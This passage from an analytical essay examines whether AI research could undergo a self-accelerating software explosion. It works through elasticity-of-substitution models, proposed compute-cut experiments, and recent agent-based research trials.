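Local data still establish the output elasticities at today's ratio. Ho and Whitfill put the output elasticity of compute at about two-thirds, based on its share of research spending. With that value, holding compute fixed cuts the returns to research by a factor of three even under a Cobb–Douglas function, and all their estimates then fall below the level needed for an explosion. If progress fails to accelerate at the start, this result doesn't depend on the value of σ far from today's ratio, which is one reason Cunningham and colleagues state the condition for acceleration in terms of local elasticities.

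### An explosion that starts and then fizzles

When a reader suggested that σ might not be constant, Whitfill agreed and said that if σ fell over time, progress might explode for a while and then fizzle once σ dropped below one.

We can work this through with the log-odds equation. We assume that ρ starts at 0.6 (σ = 2.5), close to the estimate Whitfill and Wu obtained for research compute, and falls by 0.3 with every tenfold increase in thinking. We also assume that s starts at 0.5.

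| Growth in thinking | σ | Output elasticity of thinking | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.80 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 680 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 1,650 |

The fizzle comes much later than the fall in σ. Thinking and experiments become complements after a hundredfold increase, but by then the output elasticity of thinking has risen to 0.80, and it returns to its starting value only after another hundredfold increase. With Forethought's median values, progress keeps accelerating until software has improved about 17,000-fold. A laboratory could therefore correctly find that thinking and experiments had become complements while most of the explosion was still to come.

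If σ had stayed at 2.5, a millionfold increase would have made progress about 315,000 times as fast as it is now, so a forecaster who relied on the first estimate would overestimate the pace by a factor of almost 200.

### How much one estimate should change a forecast

The more likely σ is to stay the same, the more informative a local estimate is about a millionfold increase. A small Bayesian example makes this relationship exact.

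Suppose ρ can be −0.4, 0 or 0.2 during the first tenfold increase in thinking, and we consider the three equally likely. With probability q, ρ keeps that value for the remaining five orders of magnitude. Otherwise it takes a new value, drawn at random from the same three, so it may still come out the same. The possible forecasts are:

| ρ up to tenfold | Progress at 10 | At 1,000,000 if ρ is then −0.4 | If ρ is then 0 | If ρ is then 0.2 |
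|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 65 | 1,400 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 17 | 1,000 | 15,900 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 37 | 4,200 | 42,000 |

Suppose a flawless study shows that ρ is −0.4 over the first tenfold increase. The forecast for that increase, previously between 2.4 and 3.6, becomes exactly 2.4 for any q. For a millionfold increase, the study's effect on the forecast depends on q. In the next table, the spread is one standard deviation of the logarithm of progress, written as a factor. A spread of 10 means a typical forecast is off by about a factor of 10.

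| Persistence, q | Spread at 1,000,000 before the study | Spread after | Chance of more than 50 times today's pace, before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 28 | 8 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 37 | 3 | 67% | 7% |
| 1 | 39 | 1 (none) | 67% | 0% |

If σ never persists except by chance, the study does not change the probability of a speed-up above 50. It still halves the spread, because a low σ early on reduces the gains from everything that follows. If σ always persists, as the CES function assumes, the study fully determines the forecast.

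A large explosion remains possible even when persistence is high. With q at 0.9, the most likely speed-up is 5.6-fold, but the average is 54-fold, almost entirely because of a 3 percent chance that progress becomes 1,400 times as fast. Someone planning for the worst case would care more about that small probability than about the study's accuracy.

A value of 0.9 is also a stronger assumption than it sounds, because it covers five orders of magnitude. If ρ could change after every tenfold increase, persistence at each step would have to be about 98 percent to give the same 93 percent chance that ρ stays at −0.4 throughout. With 90 percent persistence at each step, that chance falls to 71 percent.

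The example has been kind to the estimate in another way too, since the study measured AI research itself. Epoch's figure comes from factories. Let t be the probability that AI research has the same ρ as manufacturing at today's ratio, and assume that otherwise the factory data tell us nothing. The chance of a speed-up above 50 is then

(2/3) × (1 − tq)

Epoch's figure lowers that chance only from 67 to 50 percent if t and q are both 0.5, but to 13 percent if both are 0.9. Epoch's conclusion depends on both probabilities being high, while a value close to zero for either one is enough for the most sceptical position.

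On t, Whitfill and Wu's two estimates for AI laboratories, 2.58 and about zero, lie on either side of Epoch's 0.7, so they neither support nor rule out a high t. On q, Oberfield and Raval's estimate fell from 0.72 to 0.54, which would be enough to cut the ceiling from about 6 times the present pace to about 2.3 times. So even in the industry Epoch's figure comes from, σ has not stayed constant enough to determine a forecast.

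## Measurements that would shorten the extrapolation

Forecasters can depend less on σ staying constant if they ask a question they can answer with data from today's input ratio. They can also try to observe research at more extreme ratios. Economists have proposed ways of doing both.

### Is progress accelerating now?

Cunningham and colleagues think it is not obvious how researchers, AI capabilities and experiments combine to produce algorithmic progress, because nobody understands well how extra intelligence helps research. They leave that function unspecified. Instead they ask whether better AI currently speeds up AI research enough for progress to accelerate while human labour and compute stay fixed. They rewrite their condition for such an acceleration as a product of three local elasticities:

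return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have each tripled every year, which makes the return one. Steady progress has therefore required effort to grow as fast as efficiency, and progress accelerates if better algorithms raise effort by a larger proportion than they raise efficiency.

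They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models' results on many benchmarks on one scale. Across models, 1 percent more training compute goes with a score about 0.065 points higher, and they assume that a 1 percent improvement in algorithms has the same effect. Gaining one point then requires algorithms to improve by about 15 percent, so progress accelerates only if one extra point raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

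Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9 percent per point compounded over 16 points.

The fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues say. It also covers only the engineers' own work, and research needs compute too. If human work makes up a third of research costs, as Ho and Whitfill's figure for compute implies, a fourfold gain in that work raises research effort by about 60 percent, or 3 percent per point.

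Other assumptions bring the loop closer to the threshold. The 9 percent gain per point is an average over 16 points, and it has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the gain would be 19 percent per point. The paper cites an estimate that algorithms and other software are improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold.

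The calibration suggests that a self-sustaining acceleration would not happen today, but the margin is too small to rule one out. Two of the paper's economists describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft in their note for METR.

### Growth spurts

A laboratory that passed the threshold would still not know how long the acceleration will last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably improve some parts of model training much faster than others.

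Suppose that training needs two processes whose compute requirements add up, and that AI improves only one of them. If that process uses 90 percent of the compute today, even reducing its compute use to zero would raise overall efficiency only tenfold. At first, a 1 percent improvement in the process raises overall efficiency by 0.9 percent. Once the process is 100 times as efficient, another 1 percent adds only 0.08 percent. Some processes also have limited room to improve. Chip-level code that already runs at half the hardware's full efficiency can at most double in speed.

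Even if a laboratory measured the 0.9 accurately, it would not know whether AI will later start improving the other process. Local elasticities can therefore show whether progress is accelerating now, but not whether software will improve tenfold or a millionfold before the acceleration ends. The economists writing for METR find none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

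Repeated measurements would show a spurt fading if the results arrived in time. In the Cobb–Douglas case from the last section, software improved a thousandfold in 1.7 months, so even a quarterly survey would be too slow.

Repeated measurements of research budgets could also reveal σ. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. They found no data on the last. Suppose thinking and experiments each take half the budget today, and thinking then grows tenfold relative to experiments. By the log-odds equation, thinking's share falls to 28 percent if ρ is −0.4, stays at 50 percent if ρ is zero, and rises to 61 percent if ρ is 0.2. These differences are large enough to see in ordinary accounts, although a change in the relative efficiency of the two inputs could also produce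 them.

### Asking managers about a doubling

The most direct way to measure substitution would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but acknowledge that it is expensive. Using AI systems as the labour would cost less. Laboratories could spend even less by asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

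The answers would help with the local condition. A manager who expects 1.2 times the progress from doubling researchers and 1.6 times from doubling compute implies output elasticities of about 0.3 and 0.7. The answer about doubling both inputs shows whether returns to scale are constant.

The survey would provide almost no information about σ, because output after a doubling of one input is nearly the same for all the candidate values. With equal output elasticities, a manager who rounds to one decimal place would answer that output grows by a factor of 1.4 whether ρ is −0.4, 0 or 0.2.

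### Taking compute away

Under constant returns to scale, a laboratory can observe the effect of 100 times as much thinking by cutting a team's compute to a hundredth. That team makes exactly a hundredth of the progress that a team with full compute and 100 times the thinking would make. The laboratory can run this experiment now, even though it cannot hire 100 times as many researchers.

The table shows the share of its original pace that a team keeps, again with equal output elasticities at the start.

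| Compute left | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 69% | 71% | 72% |
| A tenth | 24% | 32% | 36% |
| A hundredth | 4% | 10% | 17% |

Cutting a team's compute a hundredfold would clearly distinguish the three values of ρ, whereas halving it would be as uninformative as doubling the number of researchers. In a six-month trial of the hundredfold cut, the team would make about one week's worth of normal progress if ρ is −0.4, two and a half weeks' worth if ρ is zero, and more than four if ρ is 0.2.

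A single cut in compute is not enough if the laboratory is unsure of the output elasticities. A hundredfold cut would leave a team with about 4 percent of its pace under either a ρ of −0.4 or Cobb–Douglas with a compute exponent of 0.7. Testing two sizes of cut would distinguish these cases. Under Cobb–Douglas, each tenfold cut slows the team by the same factor, whatever the exponents. With a ρ of −0.4, the first tenfold cut slows it 4.1-fold and the second 6.2-fold.

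Cuts of several sizes could also show whether σ changes as compute falls. Under the seven functions compared earlier, a thousandfold cut in compute would leave a team with between 0.16 and 4 percent of its normal pace. At 0.16 percent, the team would make about seven hours of normal progress in six months, which nobody could measure reliably. A hundredfold cut may be near the practical limit, and a forecast for a millionfold increase would still have to extrapolate across the remaining factor of 10,000.

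In 2025, Ho and Whitfill also proposed assigning compute budgets to researchers at random. Laboratories probably give more compute to their best researchers and most promising projects, so comparing well-supplied and poorly supplied teams without randomisation would exaggerate how much compute contributes.

### What could mislead the experimenters

Returns to scale may not be constant. Epoch AI notes that extra researchers help only if the work divides into different useful tasks that people can do at the same time. Suppose a 1 percent increase in both inputs raises the pace of progress by only 0.6 percent, Forethought's median value. With a ρ of −0.4, a team with a hundredth of its compute would keep 14 percent of its pace, compared with 4 percent under constant returns. An experimenter who saw the 14 percent and assumed constant returns would conclude that thinking and compute are mild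 substitutes, when they are strong complements.

A second team with a hundredth of the researchers and a hundredth of the compute would reveal the mistake, because it would keep 6 percent of its pace rather than 1 percent. Neither team would show what happens when a very large number of researchers work at once, since cutting compute adds no researchers.

Waste can also hide the effect of a cut in compute. In *ComputeWise* (2026), AI agents did research tasks on a simulated chip, and only 52 percent of the chip time went to work that their answers needed. The tasks were ones on which waste persisted, so the figure may not be typical. But a team with that much waste could lose almost half its compute without slowing down, if it cut only the waste. With a hundredth of its compute and a ρ of −0.4, it would keep 7 percent of its pace, compared with 4 percent for a team with no waste. When compute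 is halved, ignoring waste changes the predicted pace far more than switching between the values of ρ does. For a hundredfold cut, accounting for waste narrows the gap between complements and Cobb–Douglas but does not close it.

The length of the trial also matters, because a team that suddenly loses 99 percent of its compute still has plans, code and habits suited to a large cluster. If Jones is right that σ is below one for existing methods and equal to one after producers find new ones, the team might keep 4 percent of its pace in a short trial and 10 percent in a long one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that algorithms may work best at large scale partly because laboratories expected compute to keep growing. Under a lasting shortage, researchers might develop algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

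Academics have lived with such a shortage for years. Researchers who surveyed them told AIhub that those with little compute had already settled into subfields and projects that need less of it. This shows that people adapt, but it doesn't measure σ, because they adapted partly by answering different questions. To measure σ, an experimenter would have to keep the goal fixed while giving the team time to change its methods.

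Experiments may also become too small to be useful. A researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) pointed out that training on human feedback might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4. A team that can only experiment on tiny models could therefore reject a valuable method, or adopt one that fails at full scale.

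A compute cut could look worse than the situation it is meant to imitate, because a laboratory with 100 times the thinking and all its compute can still run a full-size experiment, while a team with a hundredth of the compute cannot. Ho and Whitfill proposed testing how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones. They acknowledged that testing this at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

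They also suggested experiments to measure how much software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, they would consider a software explosion less likely, and a trial that varied only researchers and compute could miss the data bottleneck.

Finally, neither a trial with human teams nor the headcount data from AI laboratories would capture any benefit from faster or better thinking. A trial with AI agents avoids that problem, but today's agents may differ too much from the systems in takeoff forecasts to represent them well.

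### Trials with AI agents

Researchers have begun building tools for such trials. *RSIGym* (2026) describes an environment in which an AI agent spends a fixed budget on data, training and evaluation, and the experimenter can change the budget while holding everything else constant. In *TasteVal* (2026), one AI system chooses and interprets experiments while another writes the code, with a limit of 40 hours on a single chip. With compute fixed, an experimenter can test the extent to which extra deliberation replaces experiments. *From Search to Research* (2026) tests each of several models at several research budgets in a search for signals that predict asset returns. Using the same design in AI research would show how the value of compute depends on the quality of the thinking.

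Much of the evidence so far comes from agents that chose how much compute to use. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), runs that used more of their compute budget scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 even among runs by the same agent and model. But an agent whose search is going well may continue for longer, so success could cause the higher compute use. *ResearchGym* (2026) found only a weak positive relationship between resources and performance, and most gains came within about nine hours.

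*AutoScientists* (2026) reports a test in which a team of agents completed experiments 1.52 times as fast with two chips as with one, and 2.18 times as fast with four. The gains were less than proportional because extra chips did not shorten the agents' reasoning. These figures imply that reasoning took about 30 percent of the time with one chip, so unlimited chips would make experiments between three and four times as fast. The bottleneck would then be thinking, whereas sceptics of a takeoff expect it to be chips. The test measured the speed of experiments rather than the progress they brought.

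Another clue is the share of research costs that goes to experimental compute. METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two leading contributors, with 25 records between them, each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on compute. They estimated that six of the records took an average of 24 hours' work each. At that rate, and at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, the labour for all 25 was worth about $90,000, so compute was about 7 percent of the total cost. When METR gave AI agents the same problem, with 32 chips and up to $10,000 each, experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. In *Athanor* (2026), where agents spent four days researching how to improve trained models, chips accounted for 91 percent.

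If σ is below one, thinking's share of cost would fall as thinking becomes cheaper, which would produce this pattern. But we can infer σ from cost shares only if someone chose the cheapest mix of inputs, and METR thinks its agents wasted experiments because the chips were always available. The agents were also worse at the work: after spending thousands of dollars, the best of them had made training about 1.5 percent faster, roughly what one or two human contributions achieve.

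Trials that cut agents' compute can mislead when the agents are weak. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), five agents could decide how to use part of their compute before submitting a training method. GPT-5.4 used little of it and was the only one to improve its result, while Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot and did worse. Agents that cannot turn extra compute into progress would lose little if an experimenter took most of it away. That small loss would look like evidence that thinking easily replaces experiments, when in fact the agents' thinking was too poor to make use of the experiments.
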